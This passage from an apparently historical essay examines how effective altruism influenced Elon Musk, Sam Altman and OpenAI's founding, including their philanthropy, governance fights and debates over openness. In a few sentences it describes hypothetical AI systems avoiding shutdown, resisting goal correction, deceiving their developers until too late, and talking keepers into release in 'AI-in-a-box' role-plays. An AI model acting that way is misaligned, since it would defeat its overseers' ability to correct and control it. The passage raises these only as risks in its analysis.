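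Accounts of the private conversations are second-hand, but there is little doubt about the basic relationship. MacAskill told the New York Times that Kurganov had briefly advised Musk on philanthropy, and that he himself had got to know Musk better through Kurganov.

MacAskill used the connection in March 2022, when Musk was thinking of buying Twitter. According to *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022), MacAskill wrote to Musk that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to the movement's causes, was interested in a joint bid. Musk asked, "Does he have huge amounts of money?" The messages became public six months later, during Twitter's lawsuit to make Musk complete the purchase.

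MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's wealth at about $24 billion and said he could easily contribute $1–3 billion, perhaps as much as $8 billion, and possibly $15 billion with outside financing. "That's a start," Musk wrote. He asked whether MacAskill could vouch for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill did, adding that both men cared about the long-term future of humanity.

Nothing came of it. In April Musk asked his banker whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion in cash. On 5 May he texted Bankman-Fried to ask who was messaging him. MacAskill clearly had access to Musk and thought they shared an aim, but in these messages Musk was interested in the money.

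In August, Musk told his 108 million followers that MacAskill's new book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, was worth reading and was "a close match for my philosophy." The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* called this endorsement "typically self-regarding." Musk was indeed praising the book for agreeing with him, and he didn't say it had changed his mind about anything. MacAskill replied with a detailed list of points on which they agreed and many on which they disagreed, including whether people should settle space any time soon.

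### Where his own money went

In November 2021 Musk gave away $5.7 billion in Tesla shares without naming the recipient. A tax filing showed that it was his own foundation (Alexander, 2022, *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*). The foundation ended 2021 with $9.4 billion and had sent about $160 million to nonprofits.

The largest grant was $55 million to St Jude, a children's research hospital in Memphis. The X Prize Foundation, Musk's partner in a prize for removing carbon from the atmosphere, received $54 million. Musk also kept promises to school districts and charities near SpaceX's launch site in Texas. The Future of Life Institute received $4 million, or 2.5% of the total.

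Alexander saw "few obvious signs" that effective altruism had affected these choices. Effective altruists might well defend the carbon prize, and the Future of Life Institute is an obvious choice for them. But the rest looks like a rich man's support for a famous hospital and his company's neighbours. The filing is a limited test of Kurganov's influence, because 2021 was early in his time as an adviser. Still, no great surge in giving followed. By 2026, according to Roytburg, the foundation had failed four years in a row to pay out the 5% of its assets that the law requires.

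Musk announced a much larger gift in October 2026. Anthropic had just committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Musk recommended giving them directly to the public instead. The next day he promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (Chapman, 2026) valued the promise at $10.66 billion, based on 73 million children and a share price of $146.03. Musk said the gift would be "the first of many" but didn't explain how it would work.

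Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, thinks both pledges are reputation management by companies that expect AI to make them unpopular. Whatever the motive, Musk's plan is almost the opposite of the movement's method, because he would give the same amount to a millionaire's child as to a poor one, and nothing to any child outside the United States. At about $5,000 per life saved, $10.66 billion would in principle save about two million people, although malaria charities could not spend nearly that much at the same price.

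### Mars and birth rates

Musk is better described as a longtermist than as an effective altruist. In 2022 he reposted Bostrom's 2003 paper on the value of settling space and called it "likely the most important paper ever written." In 2017 he had told a Tesla lawyer in a private email that he wanted more pay so he could reduce existential risk "by putting the money toward Mars." He has also said he intends to spend about half his money on a self-sustaining city there.

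Mars is a poor answer to the risk Musk says he fears most. A colony might survive an asteroid strike or a nuclear war on Earth, but it would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow the colonists, as Hassabis reportedly told him in 2012. Yet when Musk discussed AI with Isaacson in 2023, he concluded that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing."

Perhaps he thinks that AI will destroy civilisation in a way that wouldn't affect Mars, or that a colony is worth having because of other risks. Either position is defensible, but effective altruists would want to compare how much a colony reduces risk per dollar with how much AI safety research or protection against pandemics does. Musk doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

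He also treats falling birth rates as a threat to civilisation, and in 2022 called population collapse a much bigger risk than global warming. By 2025 he had thirteen children and was encouraging others to have many. He told Isaacson that total human intelligence was levelling off because people had too few children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially.

Deccan Herald suggests that Musk calls whatever threat he is fighting existential. He has described a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in terms of human destiny.

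### Asking for a pause and starting a company

In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. In April he gave the team at his new company, xAI, three goals: to build a program that could write code, a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's, and eventually an AGI that would reason and pursue the truth.

Starting xAI was technically compatible with signing the letter, although it looks hypocritical. The letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and Musk admitted that xAI was starting far behind. A pause would also have given him time to catch up, so his signature is weaker evidence that he feared AI than it would be from somebody without an AI company.

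Musk told Isaacson that he was starting xAI because he needed "to focus on making AI safe." Isaacson partly believed him, but also described Musk's resentment at having founded and funded OpenAI and then ending up outside it. Musk also worried that Google and Microsoft would build chatbots with what he considered left-wing political views.

Musk's theory of safety was that an AI trained to seek the truth would want to understand the universe, and would probably preserve humanity because people are an interesting part of it. This is an odd theory for an admirer of Bostrom, since a curious AI would still have the usual reasons to gather computing power and avoid being switched off. It might also find humanity interesting without caring whether anyone was free or happy. Musk did say "probably", but his theory still depended heavily on what the AI would find interesting.

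Starting an AI company doesn't by itself show that Musk is outside the movement, since some of Anthropic's founders had close ties to it, but it does make his public position awkward. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued in his 2026 testimony that nobody trying to make money should control AI, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) adds that he tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the questioning.

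Musk continued to warn about AI, though. In September 2026, when SpaceX already owned xAI, he joined Amodei and Sam Altman in saying that AI development needed to slow down.

### Did he take the ideas or recognise them?

If Musk took his ideas from effective altruism, meeting people in the movement should have changed his views or actions. If he only endorsed ideas he already held, he probably would have welcomed the movement where it agreed with him and ignored it elsewhere.

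The second reading fits Musk's beliefs better. He was thinking about the survival of humanity before the movement existed, and he was afraid of AI three years before he met MacAskill. He didn't change his plans when MacAskill disagreed with him about settling space. Bostrom, whom Musk has praised more than any other thinker in this area, takes no credit for Musk's outlook. Bostrom told Deccan Herald that Musk is "not a follower of any one particular school of thought" and tends to reach his own conclusions.

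But Musk got some of his ideas from others. Hassabis persuaded him that AI was dangerous, and Bostrom's work made "existential risk", the phrase Musk used in his 2017 email, the standard term. Neither influence came from effective altruism as a movement, and Bostrom had been writing about existential risk for a decade before the movement had a name.

The strongest evidence that the movement influenced Musk is his $10 million gift. Tallinn paid for the conference, his institute circulated the letter, and Musk cited the letter's signatories as his reason for giving. Without them, Musk might have given the money later or spent it on something else. The evidence is not conclusive, because Musk was already advising Tallinn's Cambridge centre and might have been looking for somewhere to give. Kurganov's influence could have been far greater if the $5 billion plan had gone ahead.

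Musk has attended the movement's events and praised one of its books, but he has not joined it, and his giving rarely follows its methods. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is Elon Musk on Board With Effective Altruism?* called his record "choppy" in 2023. Two years later he was further from the movement, and boasted of feeding USAID, the American foreign aid agency, "into the wood chipper" while working for the Trump administration.

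MacAskill responded that longtermism is not a reason to ignore suffering today, and that reducing global risks takes the kind of international cooperation Musk was helping to dismantle. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired much of the movement, said that anyone "altruistic at all" would have paid more attention to what the cuts were doing to hundreds of millions of people.

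## Sam Altman: a similar forecast of AGI, a different conclusion

Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in start-ups and coaches them, when he wrote the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* in early 2015. In it he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Later that year he helped launch OpenAI, which set out to build AGI.

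### What he believed before OpenAI

Altman thought an engineered virus was more likely to strike than a hostile machine. But a virus would probably leave some people alive, and the public already feared it. A superintelligence could kill everyone without malice, while pursuing some other goal that required resources people were using. He compared this to washing our hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. He expected someone to give a program the goal "survive and reproduce" sooner or later, and thought many other goals would have the same result. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often meet their goals in ways nobody predicted.

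Altman thought it difficult to hold a strong opinion on whether the danger was ten years away or a hundred, because progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". He also wasn't sure that humanity could survive. One of his favourite answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, was that intelligent life always builds machines that destroy it and then hide.

This is most of the movement's argument, though Altman was vaguer about timing than 80,000 Hours is now. He also left out longtermism and did not mention future generations, calculate expected value or ask whether the money would do more good fighting malaria. He favored resisting because he was "a human programmed to survive and reproduce."

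Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also thanked seven people for reading drafts, three of whom had ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community: Dario Amodei, whom he thanked especially; Holden Karnofsky, who had criticized the Singularity Institute's work in 2012; and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, who had replied to Karnofsky.

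These readers may have influenced what Altman wrote. He had planned only a post on what to do about the danger, and added a post on why to fear it after seeing their reactions. But he was already worried enough to be writing about regulation, so their comments can't have caused his worry.

### Five requests to governments

The second post, Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2*, came out in the first week of March. Musk had been issuing similar warnings for months, and one news site ran the story as *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (Dataconomy, 2015). Altman usually thought that governments regulated technology too much. Here he wanted every government to do five things:

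1. Watch for progress. Regulators would look for groups that were training or using very capable AI, and companies would periodically show them what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
2. Require safeguards against accidents. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, approve each round of self-improvement by hand and let outsiders review parts of the code.
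3. Set rules for the first superintelligence. It could not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It would detect rival systems without acting against them, and would otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.
5. Plan for living alongside superintelligence. The most optimistic version he could see was a merger of humans and machines.

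Altman doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except honest mistakes, because people would always be the weak link. As evidence, he cited Yudkowsky's "AI-in-a-box" experiments, role-plays in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. He also admitted that nobody knew how to implement the third request. It is also hard to see why anyone would pay to build a superintelligence that was forbidden to affect the world.

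MIRI's supporters could have endorsed most of this list, but they would have had more trouble accepting its purpose, which was to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys." Altman thought a great deal depended on the first superintelligence, so he wanted careful people to build it. The cautious wing of the movement replies that good intentions don't help if nobody knows how to control the result, and that a careful team that builds an uncontrollable system first only makes the disaster happen sooner.

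The division between Altman and effective altruists was not clear-cut. By May 2015, Altman was privately making the case to Musk for building AGI, based on a forecast that someone reckless would otherwise build it first. Amodei went to work for OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic on much the same reasoning, and Tallinn invested in two of the companies he feared.

In December, when the two men launched OpenAI, an interviewer asked whether sharing powerful AI would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He thought this safer than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on a blog popular with rationalists, objected that both sides were discussing who would "use" such an intelligence "as if it were a microwave." In posts nine months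 earlier, Altman had feared a machine that nobody was using. Several such machines would protect people only if they happened to restrain one another in ways that suited people.

### Effective altruists at Y Combinator

Altman had practical dealings with the movement that same summer. Y Combinator admitted 80,000 Hours in June 2015 and treated it like any other start-up, except that it donated $100,000 instead of buying a stake. In *What’s it like being a nonprofit in Y Combinator?* (2015), 80,000 Hours reported having a useful strategy session with Altman. Gmail's founder, Paul Buchheit, was one of the charity's two regular mentors and had also read the drafts of Altman's AI posts. By the end of July, people were spending 170 hours a day on the charity's website, up from 50 when the programme began.

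William MacAskill liked the experience enough to repeat it. He took the Centre for Effective Altruism through Y Combinator in the winter of 2017, for another $100,000, as he describes in *Why nonprofits should apply to Y Combinator* (MacAskill, 2017).

This help was real, but Y Combinator gave it to many kinds of charity. It had by then funded 25 nonprofits, including the American Civil Liberties Union. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted at the time that Altman had told a reporter most charities should behave more like businesses, with "an intense focus on growth". 80,000 Hours thought Y Combinator had accepted it because career advice was bad, nobody else was fixing it and the charity could show results. 80,000 Hours had not yet ranked AI as the top problem, and Altman had published his views on AI three months before the charity joined Y Combinator.

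### The debt to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (quoted in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023)). He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

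It was an odd compliment for Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades trying to prevent that outcome. He said he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a Bloomberg newsletter that Digital Wala India reposted. Yudkowsky had recently described crying alone late at night after OpenAI's creation and thinking, "We will not rise above." A few weeks after the tweet, Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the singer Grimes.

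Some evidence supports the claim in Altman's tweet, though the tweet may well have been a provocation. His 2015 posts refer to Yudkowsky's box experiments and thank the director of the institute Yudkowsky founded. In December 2022 Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence came through his writing or other people. But Altman is vague about what was "critical", and the author he recommended in 2015 was Bostrom, not Yudkowsky.

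If the tweet is accurate, the rationalist community influenced Altman deeply and got the opposite of what it wanted. Yudkowsky meant his essays as a warning, but the warning made sense only to readers who believed AGI was possible, and in those years very few technologists did. Altman told Bloomberg that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort (Fortune (2025)). If he remembers the date correctly, he already wanted to build AGI when he wrote that it might kill everyone.

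### His opinion of the movement, and his giving

Altman has been blunter about effective altruism than about Yudkowsky. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated him, that he had called it an "incredibly flawed movement" with "very weird emergent behavior." He has been kinder to individuals. In a January 2025 interview quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #10*, he said he thought the old board had been "genuine in their level of conviction and concern" about AGI.

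Altman chooses where to give differently from effective altruists. In May 2024 he and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of their wealth, and wrote that they would concentrate on technology that helps to create abundance. He had also put about $14 million into a trial that paid 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. At $5,000 per life saved, the same sum spent on malaria nets would save about 2,800 people. The trial was research and could in principle justify its cost by improving policy, but an effective altruist would have wanted an estimate of that benefit before funding it.

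Sam Altman shares much of the effective altruism movement's forecast of AGI, and people close to the movement influenced how he presented that forecast. He doesn't call himself an effective altruist or choose causes by the movement's methods, so he is not a member.

### Releasing AGI in steps

Altman's main argument for building AGI is that the world will cope better if it arrives gradually. He made this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. In his view, nobody can write good rules for a technology before people have used it. If a company releases a weak system, people discover how it fails and how criminals misuse it, and the company can fix some of these problems before it releases a stronger one. Governments and employers also get time to adjust, whereas a laboratory that worked in secret until it had AGI would impose the whole change at once.

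Altman also made an argument about computing power. If researchers wait twenty years and then discover how to build AGI, chips will be cheap and plentiful, so the first system could improve very quickly. People in the field call such a stockpile of unused capacity a "hardware overhang." If researchers start early, the shortage of chips will slow each step.

Critics make three replies. First, each release also shows competitors what is possible and brings in money for the next model, so society has less time between releases. Second, the lessons may not carry over, because a chatbot's mistakes are visible and survivable, while a system capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until it was too late. Third, the argument about chips is much weaker if the company that makes the argument is also raising huge sums to build more chips.

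OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave both sides evidence. It made politicians pay attention to AI, as Altman had hoped. It also set off a rush of investment, and within five months Musk was assembling xAI to compete. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later alleged that the company had launched ChatGPT without warning the board (Fortune (2024)). If so, the people with the most formal responsibility for OpenAI's caution had no time to adapt to the launch.

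The case for gradual release is strongest when the risk is misuse or economic disruption, because society can learn from small failures. It is much weaker for the danger Altman described in 2015, because the first serious failure might leave no chance to learn from it.

### From 2023 to 2026

Altman's estimate of the benefits of AGI rose faster than his fear of it declined. In 2015 he thought a good outcome was possible but "not the default case." By December 2022 he was tweeting that the upsides could be so amazing that the challenges were well worth overcoming. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recounts that in 2023 he still described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and that in May of that year he signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

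That same month, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult." They wrote that the benefits were too large, the cost was falling every year and more groups were trying to build it, so a ban would need something like global surveillance and might still fail. Among those they thanked for help with the post was Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman six months later.

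By October 2025 Altman was less worried about an AI that sets out to seize power than about one that takes over by accident, he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. In 2026 he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* found this strange from someone who had once called the technology the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and asked whether people shouldn't be expected to panic about such a threat. But in September Altman joined Musk and Amodei in calling for slower development, and Fortune reported that he was hinting at a safety pact between AI companies.

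### Did he mean it?

Some critics think Altman talked about safety because it was useful. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) argued that "lip service to safety concerns" gave OpenAI cover while it moved fast. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that many of the staff who cared most about AI's dangers came to feel that Altman had turned their work against its purpose. Several of the techniques behind OpenAI's products, including training models on human feedback, had begun as safety projects.

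The charge about recruitment is only partly convincing. Altman told Bloomberg in *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) that the pitch to OpenAI's first researchers "was just come build AGI". He said it attracted original thinkers because the idea was heretical. Later, according to Hao, online forums for effective altruism and AI safety encouraged people to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind to steer the companies from inside. OpenAI benefited from the movement's worries about AI, but the movement did much of the recruiting itself.

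The best evidence that Altman was sincere is that he wrote his first posts in early 2015, when he had no AI company to protect and fear of superintelligence was more likely to make him look eccentric than responsible. He may already have been planning an AGI laboratory and may have wanted the best people to trust him, but asking governments to inspect such laboratories would have been a strange way to prepare for starting one. His warnings from 2023 are weaker evidence, because by then they also got him a hearing with the legislators who might regulate him.

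In November 2023, Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Altman's safety record as "far from perfect" but "way better than most alternatives." Achiam (2023) disclosed that he stood to gain financially from the company's success, but he had strongly opposed commercialising AI in 2019.

The more serious accusations concern Altman's honesty rather than his beliefs. Toner says he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Ilya Sutskever and Amodei both compiled memos about his conduct, which the New Yorker described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026)). Someone who truly fears AGI can still mislead the people who check his precautions, and may find it easier if he is sure his intentions are good.

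## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

Sam Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, less than three months after he had asked governments to regulate superintelligence. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not." He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."

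The exchange is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Court filings, trial exhibits and OpenAI's published replies contain dozens of the founders' messages. The messages are better evidence of what the founders believed than interviews they gave years later. But each side chose messages that helped its case, and the founders settled some matters by phone.

### From a Manhattan Project to a nonprofit

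In his first email, Altman outlined much of OpenAI's eventual design. Y Combinator would start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would "aggressively support" regulation.

Even if nobody can stop AI, a second team makes the world safer only if it is more careful than Google and doesn't make Google hurry. Altman didn't argue for either condition in his email.

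He sent a fuller plan on 24 June. He wanted the laboratory to build general AI before anyone else did and then put its power in the hands of individuals, because he thought that spreading the technology widely was the safest option. Safety, he wrote, should be "a first-class requirement." Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. They would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their profits would not depend on what they built.

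Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all." Five people was a very small group for a project meant to spread power widely.

In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field describes an October exchange in which Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk. Altman also proposed a "Safety Board", with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk wanted to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction."

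On 20 November Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise "the safety of humanity". Researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk did not address the rule in his reply. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably work better than a nonprofit alone.

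In another email that month, though, Musk suggested an independent charity devoted to "the positive advent of strong AI distributed widely to humanity". He wanted to call it Freemind, to contrast it with what he considered DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." He also offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla, writing that if he really thought AI might be the biggest existential threat in the near term, "action should follow belief."

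### The billion dollars

Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On 22 November he wrote to Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe who was helping to set up the laboratory, and told him to announce $1 billion. "This is real," Musk wrote, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

OpenAI (2015) announced that its funders had committed $1 billion. Elon Musk gave about $38 million, less than 4% of that sum, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). This is not clear evidence of a broken promise, because OpenAI had also said it would spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

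Altman asked Musk for much less. In February 2016 he requested $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of the trial documents. Musk donated at that rate in 2017, usually giving $5 million a quarter, until he withheld a payment that August. He therefore seems to have given roughly what Altman asked for and then stopped early.

### What the public heard

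The founders spent early December wording the announcement. Musk insisted that its "whole point" was to attract talented researchers, and drafted an opening about spreading AI as an extension of "all individual human wills". The final version, published on 11 December, kept most of his ideas. OpenAI would be a nonprofit with no need to make money. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world.

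The announcement contained one sentence on danger, about how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly." It did not mention extinction, the Safety Board or the rule requiring the board's consent.

The word "safely" has also since disappeared from OpenAI's announcement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the text onto the Future of Life Institute's website the day it was published, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. In both copies, OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed "as is possible safely." The page now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". "Safely" was the sentence's only limit on distribution, though the company may have removed it just to tidy an awkward phrase.

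### How beliefs about AGI became a design

The founders expected AGI to give enormous power to whoever controlled it, which was the main argument for making OpenAI a nonprofit. Shareholders would want the company to sell the technology, while a charity could give it away or refuse to release it. The articles of incorporation stated that OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person." The nonprofit form also helped OpenAI hire. On launch day, Altman told Musk that the recruits were joking about DeepMind's job offers, which didn't have "do the right thing" on their side.

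The founders also thought that many AIs would be safer than one because the AIs would keep one another in check, as Altman told an interviewer at the launch. This safeguard depends on the AIs having roughly equal abilities. If one system becomes far more capable, the others can't restrain it, however many people own them.

OpenAI favored publishing its methods partly so that no single company could keep them to itself. This openness also appealed to researchers, who like to publish.

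The hurry came from the belief that DeepMind might succeed soon. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind probably had more than a 10% chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years, though perhaps not more than 50%. He told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI needed the best people or it would "get whipped". When Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. The recruits still took less than they could have earned elsewhere. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

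These choices were hard to combine. A laboratory in a race has less time for testing, and publishing its work helps all its competitors, including careless ones. The board's veto was supposed to deal with this, but it applied only to technology that somebody had already recognised as dangerous.

### The essay that reached Musk

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is missing from the released copy of the message, wrote to Musk criticising OpenAI. Musk and his colleagues had been praising open-source AI in interviews. The correspondent warned that open-sourcing AI wouldn't solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world, linked to "Should AI Be Open?", and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

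Scott Alexander had published this essay on Slate Star Codex two weeks earlier. It opens with an imaginary history in which a group of people in the 1920s fears that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They find a design that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but the slightest mistake would blow up half the world. They send the instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly but makes a fatal accident almost certain, and within a week everyone is dead.

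Alexander then described AI development as a race between "Dr. Good", who tests a system until he is confident that it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers join him, but if he publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

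The argument depends on two assumptions: that there could be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in perhaps a few weeks, and that a powerful AI is hard to control and may resist attempts to correct its goals. Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI develops slowly and is easy to control. But he thought the dangers in that case, such as a monopoly or greater inequality, were too small to justify risking everyone's life if AI develops quickly and is hard to control. Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so Alexander replied that it shouldn't be open source "any more than nukes should."

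Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever answered within the hour and accurately summarised the argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has a lot of hardware. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would make sense "to start being less open."

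Sutskever then redefined the "Open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He said that sharing everything was still right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

This is direct evidence that an argument from the rationalist community reached OpenAI's founders and that they took it seriously. It is weaker evidence that the argument changed their minds, because Altman's June 2015 plan already included an ongoing discussion about what to publish, and his November rule would have let the board withhold dangerous technology. Sutskever may have been describing a policy he already favoured.

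He also accepted only part of Alexander's argument. He proposed sharing research now and stopping later, which works only if OpenAI can tell when to stop. In a hard takeoff there might be very little warning. Sutskever had a reasonable reply, which he gave Musk in a different discussion that February. He said nobody could build AGI yet because the field lacked "key ideas". If so, publishing the methods of 2016 would not have given Dr. Amoral a working AGI, though it could still have helped him build one sooner.

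The exchange also shows how much OpenAI's public message differed from its private plans. In December Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, that "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Three weeks before the launch, he had proposed a rule that would have prevented that. The founders later became somewhat franker. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a magazine's fact checker explaining that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology, and Musk approved it. In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which stated that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

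Under the draft charter, if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether the project was careful and shared its values.

Nick Bostrom's view was similar to Sutskever's but more careful. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) judged that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but that its later effects were complicated. How desirable they were might depend on whether the aim was to help people now alive or to count future generations equally. Openness could bring the benefits of AI sooner, which matters most to people who would otherwise die before it arrived, while a longtermist would accept a delay in return for a small reduction in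 risk.

### The fight over control

By December 2016 Musk was worried that OpenAI would not catch up with DeepMind. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because people felt less urgency.

The cost of computing then made the question pressing. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that 95% of progress came from running large experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so a laboratory needed ten to a hundred times more hardware to compete. In July he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors. He thought there was a real chance of reaching AGI within about eight years and estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion, a sum that a charity would have struggled to raise.

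That summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published Brockman's notes of a conversation in which Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit when it released the notes, but his email to Neuralink supports the account. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

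The negotiations soon turned to who would be in charge. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each, leaving under 16% for everyone else. In September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. As new investors joined, the board would grow to perhaps sixteen, and his share of the votes would fall to a quarter.

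But under Musk's terms, the board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. His four appointees could therefore have blocked every addition and kept their majority. He might never have done this, but the plan relied on his not wanting to.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the arrangement gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind, so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

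Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

OpenAI next considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public. Its safety staff raised concerns, and Musk refused to support it. On 31 January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." Andrej Karpathy, a founding member whom Musk had hired to work at Tesla the year before, proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for AI research. OpenAI's finances also led Karpathy to part of Alexander's conclusion. He thought that a laboratory too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing, because Google could copy its advances at once.

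Brockman still wanted to expand OpenAI and, if possible, keep it a nonprofit. He urged the company to put more effort into safety rather than race to the finish, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left the board in February. That December he said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

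Both sides appealed to the fear that had led them to start OpenAI. Musk thought a weak OpenAI would leave AGI to Hassabis, while Brockman and Sutskever thought a strong one under Musk could be just as dangerous. Musk's fear seems to have been real, since he had held it for years and spent money on it. But each remedy he favoured in 2017 and 2018 would have put him or his company in charge.

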